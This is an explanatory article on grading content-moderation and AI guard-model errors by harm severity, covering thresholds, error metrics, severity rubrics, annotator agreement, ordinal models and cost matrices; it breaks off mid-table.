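# Auditing AI moderation errors by severity and sending the most harmful ones to human review

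## How automated moderation works and why its errors differ in harm

Content moderation is the work of finding material that breaks a service's rules or the law, and acting on it. Large services now find most of this material automatically. In early 2023, automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos that YouTube removed, according to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Similar software screens what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that automated moderation must be temporary. Six years later, two of its staff, York and McSherry, treated it as permanent in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026).

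A *moderation model* is a classifier or language model used to determine whether an item breaks a policy. An *item* can be a post, a prompt, an AI response, an image or a video. Moderation models often make mistakes, most of them trivial, but a few ruin or end lives. Anyone who audits such a model, or chooses which of its decisions a person should check, needs a way to tell the harmful mistakes from the trivial ones.

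### One post from upload to appeal

Suppose a man posts a message on a social network telling his former partner that he knows where she parks and will be waiting tonight. The network's policy prohibits threats of violence, and longer internal guidelines explain how to treat doubtful cases. When he uploads the message, software compares it with databases of known violating material. This works well for copies of abuse images but can't detect a newly written threat. The post goes live within seconds, and a moderation model scores it shortly before or after.

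The score is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the model's confidence that the item breaks the policy. A *threshold* is a cut-off on that score. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, used two thresholds for a hate-speech detector. Their system allowed posts that scored below 0.031 and automatically flagged posts above 0.80. Posts in between went to a *reviewer*, a human who judges the items the system sends. They chose the thresholds that sent the fewest posts to review while letting through at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They set the stricter limit on missed hate because they considered it the more serious error. The system sent 13.8% of ordinary English test posts to review.

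With those cut-offs, a score of 0.62 would put the parking message in the review queue. While it waits, the network might leave it fully visible or demote it so that fewer people see it.

The reviewer can then choose from a range of actions. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) covers demotion, loss of payments, removal and account suspension. A hosting provider that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must also promptly inform the authorities. The man receives a statement of reasons, which must mention any use of automation. He has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform must not decide his complaint by automated means alone. If his complaint fails, he can go to an outside dispute body, whose decision is not binding. His former partner has the same right to complain if she reported the post and the platform left it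 up.

Chatbots can be moderated in a similar way, with a *guard model* that scores the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer, or both. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes one that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories, with separate scores for harassment and threatening harassment. The chatbot writes its answer regardless of the result. The developer sets the rules for whether to show the answer, withhold it, ask a reviewer or act against the user's account.

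OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block content. A score represents the model's confidence that an item belongs in a category, not how much harm the item can do. In the guide's worked example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. The classification is correct, but few people would want to block the film. A chatbot's refusal can also be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing.

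### Counting errors

A *miss* is a violating item that the system lets through, and a *false alarm* is an acceptable item that it flags or acts on. The counts below are invented, for a model that flags or passes 100,000 posts.

| | Model flags it | Model lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 800 | 200 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Acceptable posts | 1,000 (false alarms) | 98,000 | 99,000 |
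| Total | 1,800 | 98,200 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of violating items that the model catches, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that violate the policy, here 800 of 1,800, or 44%. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that violate the policy, here 1%. Some platforms count views instead of items, as Facebook does for its prevalence figure and YouTube does for its "violative view rate", so a post that nobody viewed isn't counted.

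Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent posts, and raising it does the reverse. A similar tradeoff appears among the models compared in *Safety-Flag* (2026), where those with fewer false alarms tend to miss more violations.

Precision also falls as violations become rarer, even if the model stays the same. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the model in the table would have a precision of about 7%. Some of the worst content is far rarer than that. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 33 posts carrying the platform's own label for threats in a sample of 4.3 million English text posts from the social network Bluesky. The label surely missed some threats, but if it were complete, a model that wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable posts would raise about 1,300 false alarms for every threat.

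*Accuracy*, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 98.8% in the table. A model that flagged nothing at all would reach 99.0%. Researchers therefore often prefer *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ignores the huge number of harmless posts that the model correctly leaves alone:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + misses)

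For the table, this gives 1,600 / 2,800, or 0.57. A model that caught 900 violations, missed 100 and raised 1,250 false alarms would also score 0.57, with half the misses. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, warns that models with similar accuracy or F1 can make very different mixes of errors, so it also reports the gap between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

Separating misses from false alarms still leaves a problem. Suppose that 190 of the 200 misses in the table are insults and ten are credible death threats. Now suppose instead that all 200 are insults. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 come out identical in the two cases, because only the number of misses enters the formulas. The same thing can happen when a test set does record severity. *Case as Judge* (2026) works with items labelled low, mid and high risk, and merges all three into "unsafe" for its binary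 scores, so that a missed high-risk item costs exactly as much as a missed low-risk one. (Its metrics do include the recall on the worst-served label, which recovers some of the lost detail.)

### What makes one error worse than another

The severity of a moderation error depends mostly on how much harm the item can do, how many people it reaches, who gets hurt, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how drastic the system's action was. Several of these factors have a basis in the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to consider the severity and probability of the risks they create. The Council of the European Union's text gives as examples the number of people affected, irreversibility, and the difficulty of restoring the earlier situation. Applying this passage to single errors is a natural extension, but the passage itself concerns risks across a whole service.

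Moderation errors differ in harm partly because the missed posts do. A missed insult leaves someone offended and perhaps less willing to post again, while a missed credible threat can end in a death that a warning to the target or the police might have prevented. Models are not necessarily better at catching the more harmful posts, and a good score on rudeness can be a poor guide to performance on threats. Chou and colleagues tested seven language models on Bluesky posts and looked at those on which all the human judges agreed. The models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts. On threats and on intolerance, they almost never flagged an acceptable post, but all except GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b caught a substantially lower share of the violations. The study used 2025 models and English text posts, so the size of the gap may well differ today.

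*Reach*, the number of people who see an item, greatly increases some harms but barely affects others. A false health cure with two million views is a bigger problem than the same claim with twenty, but the parking message needs only one reader to cause harm. Reach also depends on time, since automatic removal within seconds prevents nearly all views, while a post that waits for a reviewer can keep gaining them.

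An average error rate can hide who bears the errors. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), a legal critique of using accuracy as the yardstick, gives the example of a system that is right 99.99% of the time but whose few errors fall mostly on LGBTQ people or racial minorities. The harm also depends on the user's circumstances. A 12-day Facebook ban would be a nuisance for most users, but a man with stage-four lung cancer told the BBC, in *Angry, confused and worried about police*, that a mistaken one had cut him off from the patient groups he called his "lifeline".

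His account was restored. A platform can restore a deleted post in a moment, but not always what the user lost in the meantime. The BBC also spoke to a Dutch shop owner who lost clients along with an Instagram account that had more than 5,000 followers and had taken five years to build. When moderation misses a violation, the harm can also be hard to undo. Little may be lost if an insult is removed an hour late, but removing an intimate photograph does not retrieve the copies that people have saved.

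Much of the harm from a false alarm comes from what the system does to the user. If it wrongly hides a joke, fewer people read the joke. If it wrongly reports the same person to the police for child abuse, he may face an investigation and lose his job and friends, even if officers later clear him. In 2025 more than 500 people contacted the BBC about account bans they considered mistaken, many of them for supposed child sexual exploitation. Instagram banned one former teacher from London in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored his account and apologised at the end of July, then banned him again. He feared that the police would come to his door. An error rate can't be estimated from these reports because the people chose to come forward, and Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one on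 Facebook or Instagram. The reports do show how much harm a false alarm can do when the accusation is serious, and that an appeal to a human does not always correct it.

An action can also be too mild. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account. After human reviewers examined it, the company banned it for violating its usage policy but did not alert the police. About eight months later the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a police referral, but that it would refer the same account today under its revised criteria. Lawsuits described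 in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. The company denies this.

In a table of misses and false alarms, this account would count as a success because the system flagged it and the company confirmed a violation. Any error was in the choice of action, and nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. An audit that compares only the labels "violating" and "acceptable" would overlook this case.

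### What an audit and a review queue are each for

An audit estimates how often a system makes errors and, ideally, how severe they are. The auditor uses a known random rule to pick a set of items, called an *audit sample*, and has people relabel them without relying on the system's verdict. If the rule covers all traffic, the sample can include posts that scored near zero and that no user reported. Reviewers also need checks, and Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes periodic ones to confirm that they apply the company's policies consistently. In the EU, most providers must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools at least once a year. Under the Council of the European Union's text, the largest platforms must also submit to independent audits.

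A review queue is meant to change what happens to particular items, preferably before many people see them. It works poorly as an audit because, as Ofcom points out, reviewers usually see only what a classifier or a user has already flagged, so they never see harmful posts that the classifier missed and nobody reported. A random sample would be a poor way to choose items for the queue, too, since reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless posts.

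Auditing errors and ordering a review queue both require judging severity. A report of 200 misses doesn't tell the operator how urgent they are, and even assigning numerical weights to errors presupposes some ranking of them. In a queue, that ranking determines which cases wait. Ofcom describes how, when reviewers simply take the oldest report first, a highly harmful post that is attracting millions of viewers can sit behind a backlog of comparatively harmless ones. Meta has disclosed that it weighs how likely an item is to violate policy, how fast it is spreading, and how severe the harm could be. These criteria can conflict, since prioritizing spread protects many people from fairly mild posts while prioritizing severity protects fewer people from dangerous ones. A platform with too few reviewers to do both has to decide how to weigh the number of insults and the size of their audience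 against a single threat.

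## Writing a severity scale and training a model to apply it

A severity scale is an ordered set of harm levels, each with a written description so that different people, or a model, can grade an item roughly the same way. To build one, a policy team decides which features make an item more harmful and describes the levels for each topic. Several annotators then grade the same items independently, and the team rewrites the descriptions where their grades differ.

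### Choosing what counts as worse

Much of the current thinking about severity goes back to *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a study based on interviews with 52 people over ten months. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation and platform policy, and twelve were ordinary social media users. Each participant ranked 20 kinds of content covered by platform rules, from spam to child abuse, and explained their ranking aloud.

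The researchers identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect how severe a harm seems. Participants generally considered harm worse when it affected more people, needed an urgent response, hurt someone vulnerable, or left the victim no choice. Their judgments also depended on the poster's apparent intent, their own experience, and whose perspective they took, since the target usually suffers more than a viewer. Participants disagreed about the last dimension, whether harm is worse in public or in private. Sexual blackmail by private message isolates the victim, while public harassment can drive people offline entirely.

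Most participants gave so much weight to vulnerability that they ranked abuse of individual children above coordinated attacks on many adults. Legality mattered little, even to participants with legal expertise. Frequency also mattered little, since participants ranked child exploitation far above spam, which is far more common. A platform that based its severity levels on the criminal code or the volume of user reports would therefore depart from how these people judged harm.

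Such judgments are hard to turn into a rubric because an annotator can see the post but not what the poster was thinking or the target's situation. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) notes that this taxonomy is based on what users perceive rather than on observable features of the content. For *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) worked with ethics specialists to define seven dimensions for grading chatbot responses, most of which an annotator can check in the text.

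| Dimension | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Educates | Aims to cause harm or distress |
| Content | Discusses a harmful act | Gives instructions for it or incites it |
| Impact | Targets an individual | Targets a group or society |
| Context | Harmful only in some contexts | Harmful in any context |
| Subjectivity | Reports facts or statistics | Expresses opinions |
| Attitude | Warns against the harm | Supports it |
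| Graphic detail | Absent | Present |

The list has no separate dimension for urgency or the target's vulnerability, although both mattered in the interviews. Its impact dimension can also conflict with the interviewees' view that harm to one child may outrank an attack on many adults. A team adapting the list for social media would probably want to add urgency and vulnerability.

### Describing the levels

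How much a dimension matters depends on the topic. Graphic detail makes a description of violence worse but has little to do with identity theft. Yin and colleagues therefore wrote a separate rubric for each of 11 topics, including violent crime, hate, self-harm, weapons and misinformation. In every topic, level 0 means safe, and levels 1 to 4 run from low to extreme risk. For privacy invasion, level 1 covers news and education about data breaches, and level 2 covers general methods or fictional hacking. Level 3 includes detailed instructions for spying on a person, and level 4 includes detailed strategies for obtaining state or commercial secrets. Each level comes with examples for annotators to compare against.

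A rubric for threats on a social network might look like this (the levels and examples are invented):

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Violent words, no threat | "This commute is killing me" |
| 1 | Wishes someone harm | "I hope you break your leg" |
| 2 | Vague threat, no identifiable target | "Some people here should watch their backs" |
| 3 | Threat against an identifiable person | "Next time I see you, I'll hurt you" |
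| 4 | The same, with signs of a plan or the means to carry it out | A message to a former partner about where she parks and who will be waiting tonight |

The last example is hard to grade because the words alone could come from a friend planning a surprise. A rubric needs a rule for such cases. Yin and colleagues told their annotators to grade an ambiguous response by its least severe reading, so a remark about "coke" counts as one about a soft drink. This rule works well for slang, but it would put the parking message at level 0. For threats, it seems safer to grade the worst plausible reading and record separately how likely that reading is.

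### Scales in use

Existing scales differ in what their levels measure and how many they have. Microsoft sells filters for AI systems that grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm separately. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) grades how models that read both text and images respond to harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) grades chatbots' unsafe answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a category between safe and unsafe.

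| Scale | Levels | What raises the level |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Safe, low, medium, high | More severe content within a category |
| Shi and colleagues | 0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10 | From no harm, to minor and reversible, to irreversible but not lethal, to lethal or catastrophic |
| Yuan and colleagues | Negligible, low, moderate, high | Worse possible harm, greater likelihood of harm, or both |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Safe, controversial, unsafe | Harm that is explicit rather than dependent on context or audience |

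Microsoft's scale has several levels, so a customer can choose where filtering begins. Microsoft sets the default for text at medium. An older service, Content Moderator, gave only binary labels, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. The "safe" level includes violent or sexual terms used in journalistic, scientific and medical writing. Microsoft's *Public Preview* numbers the levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, but these numbers don't mean that an item rated 6 does three times the harm of one rated 2.

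Qwen3Guard's "controversial" category covers responses that "could become risky or offensive depending on context or audience", which is different from being moderately harmful. A mild joke and a possible death threat could both belong there. How an operator treats the category can change the results considerably. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored the model on four text benchmarks, once counting controversial items as safe and once as unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation test set, its F1 was 80.8 when they counted as safe and 68.2 when they counted as unsafe. On SafeRLHF, counting them as unsafe did better, with 69.9 against 64.3. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from where each benchmark sets the boundary between safe and unsafe.

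OpenAI's scale combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. This suits a chatbot's answer, whose danger depends on whether someone could really act on it. But it also means that, under the short definitions Yuan and colleagues give, an extremely unlikely catastrophe fits both "negligible", because of its low likelihood, and "high", because of its worst case. Recording potential harm and likelihood separately would avoid this overlap and show later readers which one produced the grade.

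Yuan and colleagues used the scale to compare a new way of training chatbots with their older one. The older method taught a model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. The new one, *safe-completion*, rewards each answer with its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a mild one. The researchers generated four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model then graded the harm of the unsafe answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

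The clearest evidence comes from two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less often moderate or high in harm. Human reviewers, who also judged without the policy, rated a third fewer of its answers as clearly unsafe than of the other model's. The difference in harm was larger between GPT-5 Thinking and the older o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderate or high in harm, against 42.7% of o3's, but those two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

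Counting unsafe answers alone would have missed part of this. On malicious prompts about illicit acts, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair gave slightly more unsafe answers than its counterpart, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra ones were mostly mild. The severity percentages can also mislead on their own. Because they are shares of the unsafe answers, they measure how bad a failure tends to be but not how often a serious one happens. To get the rate of serious failures, an auditor has to multiply them by the rate of unsafe answers.

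Shi and colleagues report both how often models give harmful answers and how severe those answers are. Qwen3VL-235B gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on did so 11.9% of the time. The average severity of those harmful answers was 60.6 out of 100 for Qwen and 47.8 for Claude. An average can hide the worst cases, because a set of answers that all score 5 on the 0–10 scale has the same mean as an even mix of 1s and 9s. An auditor would learn more about lethal harm from the share of answers scored 7 or above.

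### Measuring agreement on ordered labels

Before using a scale, a team needs to know whether annotators can apply it consistently. Suppose two annotators each grade the same 100 items from 0 to 4, use every level 20 times, and agree on 60 items. In one version of the story, all 40 disagreements are between levels 0 and 1. In another, they are all between 0 and 4. The second pair is obviously in much more trouble, but the usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, can't tell them apart:

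κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 20%, so κ = (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5 for both pairs.

Statistics for ordered labels count a disagreement as worse the further apart the two grades are. *Quadratically weighted kappa* uses the squared distance:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed mean squared distance / mean squared distance expected by chance)

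The distance expected by chance in this example is 4. The first pair's observed distance is 0.4, so its score is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90. The second pair's is 6.4, so its score is 1 − 6.4/4 = −0.60. *Krippendorff's alpha* is also 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, but it can handle any number of annotators and missing grades. Its ordinal version measures the distance between two levels roughly by how many of the assigned grades fall between them.

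Yin and colleagues had six annotators grade 200 responses, with at least three grading each response. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to several annotators and ignores the order of the levels, was 0.53, while ordinal alpha was 0.67. The higher alpha suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring levels. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.80 is reliable and about 0.67 is the lowest that supports tentative conclusions. Labels of this quality are good enough for comparing models across hundreds of items, but a single annotator's grade is an unreliable basis for deciding what happens to one post.

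A high ordinal statistic can also mislead. The first pair above scored 0.90 but disagreed on whether 40 items had anything wrong with them. If the platform removes everything from level 1 upward, those disagreements matter most. A team should therefore also measure agreement at each cut-off where the platform's action changes.

### When people rank harms differently

Low agreement can have several causes that need different remedies. Sometimes an annotator has misread the rubric, or the rubric is vague, and a clearer description with a new example solves the problem. Sometimes annotators lack context, such as the earlier messages in a thread. Discussing the disputed items with annotators usually reveals the cause. If they understand the rule, have the same facts and still disagree, they probably hold different values, and editing the rubric further won't help.

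Such differences can be large between countries. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant judged 33 of 66 types of harmful content by saying how much they would fine the poster and how much Facebook should spend to remove the content immediately.

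The countries agreed most about the types at the top and bottom of the ranking and least about those in the middle. Every country ranked clickbait last or second to last. For depictions of self-injury and for the sexualisation of minors, the highest and lowest national ranks were 45 places apart. Sales of marijuana ranked high in Vietnam and Indonesia and low in the United States and Brazil. With only about 100 answers per type in each country, any single rank is imprecise, but sampling noise is unlikely to account for gaps this wide.

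Jiang and colleagues recommend adapting moderation to individual countries, or perhaps to groups of countries with similar rankings. The evidence for such groups is weak. Their best grouping scored 0.13 on a scale where 1 means clearly separate clusters, and two of its five groups contained only one country each. Jiang and colleagues also warn against treating low-ranked content as unimportant, since ordinary users may not know what harm selling prescription drugs can do.

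Individuals can also overlook harm when they judge severity. One participant in the study by Scheuerman and colleagues considered non-consensual sexual images fairly minor, reasoning that he would be to blame for having shared them. A platform can reasonably consider popular opinion when grading adult nudity or marijuana in a given country, but popular opinion is a poor reason to lower the level for sexual images of children or of people who never consented.

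Averaging is rarely a good way to resolve conflicting grades. If half the annotators choose level 1 and half choose level 4, the mean is 2.5, which is no annotator's view. It is better to keep all the grades, have someone responsible for the policy decide which standard applies where, and write the reason into the rubric. An audit can then check the model against that decision and still report how much the annotators disagreed.

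The survey also suggests that the steps between levels are unequal. On a five-point scale of how upsetting each type was, Americans rated child exploitation imagery 1.9 times as high as clickbait. When they could name any sum of money, the ratio was almost 15. In every country, the amounts fitted an exponential curve:

severity = A × e^(k × rank)

Here rank runs from 1 for the mildest type to 66 for the worst. For the United States k was 0.029, so severity doubled about every 24 places. The exact ratios are unreliable because the two questions covered different things and the researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became zero, which exaggerates ratios. But a five-point scale clearly can compress differences at the top, so a team should not use the level numbers directly as weights for errors.

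### What guard models catch at each level

With a graded test set, an auditor can see which violations a model misses. Yin and colleagues tested seven guard and general models on 988 responses written by language models and labelled by people. The table gives the percentage of responses that each of four models flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
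| LlamaGuard3-8B | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |

The low figures at level 1 may reflect a difference in policy rather than a failure to detect harm. Level 1 for hate includes official statistics and news reports without graphic description, which most policies allow. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of the data used to train BingoGuard to separate safe from unsafe responses, because including it hurt performance on other benchmarks.

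LlamaGuard3, a widely used guard model from Meta, missed about a quarter of the level 4 responses, the most harmful ones. It did no better on them than on level 3 responses, and the two-point drop between the levels is small enough to be chance. An auditor couldn't see this from the overall rate of 58.6%, which combines mentions of hate statistics with instructions for mass violence. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but an auditor would need the same breakdown by level to find out.

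Yin and colleagues also trained BingoGuard to name the severity level. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each level, was 78.4. GPT-4o reached 44.2 from instructions alone and 54.3 with five worked examples. BingoGuard had an advantage because its training responses were made in a similar way to those in the test. On outside benchmarks for classifying responses as safe or unsafe, it led the next best model by only about two points.

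Training the model on both tasks together improved its severity ratings but barely changed how many harmful responses it caught. A version trained on severity alone scored 69.3 at naming levels, nine points lower than the version trained on both tasks. The model caught 79.2% of harmful responses when trained with the severity task and 78.9% without it. Operators can therefore expect severity levels to help them sort violations rather than find more of them.

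### Why a model's confidence does not measure severity

The probability that a guard model already gives for "unsafe" can't replace a severity scale, because it represents confidence, not harm. The training data usually give a mild insult and a bomb recipe the same label, "unsafe", so a model does best by giving both a probability close to 1 and isn't rewarded for giving the more harmful item a higher number. The parking message from earlier, at 0.62, could easily score below an unmistakable slur at 0.99.

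Yin and colleagues tested whether a guard model's probability of "unsafe" tracks severity, using responses that really were unsafe. The average probability did not rise steadily with severity for LlamaGuard3 or for MD-Judge, another guard model. LlamaGuard3 and BingoGuard both averaged above 0.9 at every severity level, which leaves little room to tell the levels apart. The researchers then looked at 279 queries that each had several responses in the test set. Ranking the responses by probability contradicted the ranking by severity for 56 queries with LlamaGuard3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with BingoGuard, even though BingoGuard had learned to name severity levels.

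Better calibration would not fix this. If 99% of the items that score 0.99 violate the policy, the score is perfectly calibrated at that level but does not measure harm. An operator needs one score for whether an item violates the policy and another for how much harm it could do.

### Training a model to predict ordered levels

The simplest way to predict severity is to treat the levels as separate classes. This ignores their order, so ordinary training penalises mistaking level 4 for level 5 as much as mistaking it for level 1. *Ordinal* models take the order into account. On a five-level scale, such a model estimates four probabilities, one for each boundary: P(level > 1), P(level > 2), P(level > 3) and P(level > 4).

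In the standard version, the model computes a single risk number r for the item and compares it with thresholds β₁ < β₂ < β₃ < β₄, which it learns in training and which are the same for all items:

P(level > k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − βₖ))

Because the thresholds increase, the probabilities can only fall as k rises. The probability of a particular level comes from subtraction, with P(level > 0) = 1 and P(level > 5) = 0:

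P(level = k) = P(level > k − 1) − P(level > k)

Suppose the model gives a post probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10 of being above levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Levels 1 to 5 then have probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10. Level 4 is the most likely, and the expected level is 3.35. Training treats whether the post is above each of those four levels as a separate yes-or-no question. If the true level is 5, a confident prediction of level 4 gets one question wrong and a confident prediction of level 1 gets all four wrong, so the larger mistake adds more to the training loss.

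Wang and colleagues used this method for SafeAtlas Guard, a family of models that grade images, users' requests and chatbots' responses. They softened the training labels by giving some weight to neighbouring levels, because the boundaries are blurry. They also converted the expected level to a risk score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (expected level − 1) / 4

The post above would score about 59. On 5,000 held-out items, the largest model predicted the exact level 71.5% of the time and was within one level 96.6% of the time.

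The model agreed less closely with people, but still reasonably well. Five annotators graded 600 items, and the model matched their most common grade exactly on 59.8% of them and within one level on 91.7%, with a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.81. The original labels, produced by the same process as the training data, matched people less well, at 52.5% exactly and a weighted kappa of 0.73. Training apparently averaged out some of the noise in the labels. In a separate test, people compared pairs of items. They agreed with the model's order 96.6% of the time when the two scores differed by at least 50 points, but only 34.4% of the time when the scores differed by less than 5, partly because people could declare a tie. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one item is more severe than another.

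A more basic problem is that the levels for requests and responses measure how certain it is that an item is unsafe, not how harmful it is. Wang and colleagues based these levels on labels from three existing guard models. Items that all three labeled safe went to the bottom level, items that all three labeled unsafe went to the top, and disputed items went in between. An obvious but minor insult could therefore end up at the top. The researchers did check that the share of unsafe items rose from level to level, but that only confirms that the levels track certainty. Their results are good evidence that ordinal training works, but to get a model that grades harm, a team would have to train it on labels from a rubric like that of Yin and colleagues.

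The single risk number also has a limitation. The parking message is probably either harmless or extremely serious, so a good forecast would put most of its weight on the two ends of the scale. But with shared thresholds, two items with the same r get identical forecasts, so the model can't distinguish this message from one that is clearly of medium severity. Predicting each level as a separate class allows that distinction, though the model then has to learn the order of the levels from the data.

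## Grading errors instead of counting them

To grade an error, an auditor needs to know both how harmful the item was and what the system did with it, because an error can be much more or less severe than the item. The parking message is level 4 on the threat scale above, whatever the network does with it. If the network removes it and alerts the police, there is no error, but if the network leaves it up, someone may die. A father's photo of his sick toddler, taken for a doctor, is level 0, but reporting him to the police for it is a severe error.

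### What a binary table loses

An auditor can describe a moderation error by its direction (miss or false alarm), the item's true severity level, the distance between that level and the one the system assigned, and the action the system took. The decisions below are invented, and every post at level 1 or above breaks the policy.

| Post | True level | Assigned level | Action | Entry in a binary table |
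|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hope you break your leg" | 1 | 0 | Left up | Miss |
| The parking message | 4 | 0 | Left up | Miss |
| "This commute is killing me" | 0 | 1 | Removed | False alarm |
| "This commute is killing me" | 0 | 4 | Account banned, police alerted | False alarm |
| The parking message | 4 | 1 | Removed | Correct |
| "I hope you break your leg" | 1 | 4 | Account banned, police alerted | Correct |

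A binary table counts the two misses as equal and the two false alarms as equal. It can't record the errors in the last two rows, because the system flagged a violating post both times. In one case it deleted a credible threat without alerting anyone, and in the other it reported someone to the police for a nasty remark.

The distance between a model's rating and the correct one helps to diagnose the model but is a poor measure of harm. Rating a level 0 post as level 1 and rating a level 3 post as level 4 are both errors of one level. The first gets a harmless post removed, while the second may change nothing if the platform treats levels 3 and 4 alike.

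Binary labels can also hide harmful content before anyone tests a model. For *Beyond Hate*, annotators regraded 2,030 memes from a benchmark that labels each meme only as hateful or not. The benchmark labels 92% of the racist memes as hateful, but only 35% of those that attacked the legitimacy of political opponents or called for their elimination. A platform may well choose to allow the other 65%, but it should know that the benchmark scores a model as correct for letting them through.

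Developers and platforms often publish error rates that pool all levels of harm. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for finance, healthcare and law, reports a miss rate of 10.5% on its own test. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. These headline figures pool all of Meta's rules, and because they count pieces of content, they don't show how many people lost an account.

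### Putting a cost on each outcome

A *cost matrix* lists the cost C(a, s) of taking each action a on an item whose true level is s. The costs below are invented, and a cost of 1 equals one mild miss, which is a level 1 post left up.

| Action | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 0 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| Remove | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Remove and ban the account | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
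| Remove, ban and alert the police | 100 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

Each column has a zero for the action that the policy calls for. Misses get more serious from left to right along the top row, and false alarms get more serious down the level 0 column. An auditor might record a case like the ChatGPT account in Tumbler Ridge in the cell for a level 4 threat that led to a ban but no police alert. The matrix omits the assigned level because it matters here only through the action it leads to. If a model only assigns levels, the auditor can use the assigned levels as the rows.

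The *severity-weighted error* is the average cost over all n decisions:

severity-weighted error = (1/n) × Σ C(aᵢ, sᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the action on item i and sᵢ is the item's true level. If every wrong action gets a penalty of 1, the formula gives the ordinary error rate. *Safety-Flag* uses only two penalties, one for all misses and one for all false alarms.

When annotators disagree about the true level, the auditor can average the penalties instead of the grades. Suppose three of five annotators read the parking message as harmless and two grade it level 4. If the auditor treats the split as a 40% chance of a real threat, the expected penalty for leaving the message up is 0.4 × 100, or 40. The expected penalty for removing it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 40, or about 17, the lowest of the four actions.

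### A system with fewer errors can do more harm

Suppose two systems judge the same 10,000 posts, of which 100 are level 4.

| Error | Cost of each | Number by A | Cost for A | Number by B | Cost for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild miss (level 1 left up) | 1 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Severe miss (level 4 left up) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| Wrongful removal (level 0 removed) | 2 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
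| Total | | 40 | 50 | 20 | 417 |

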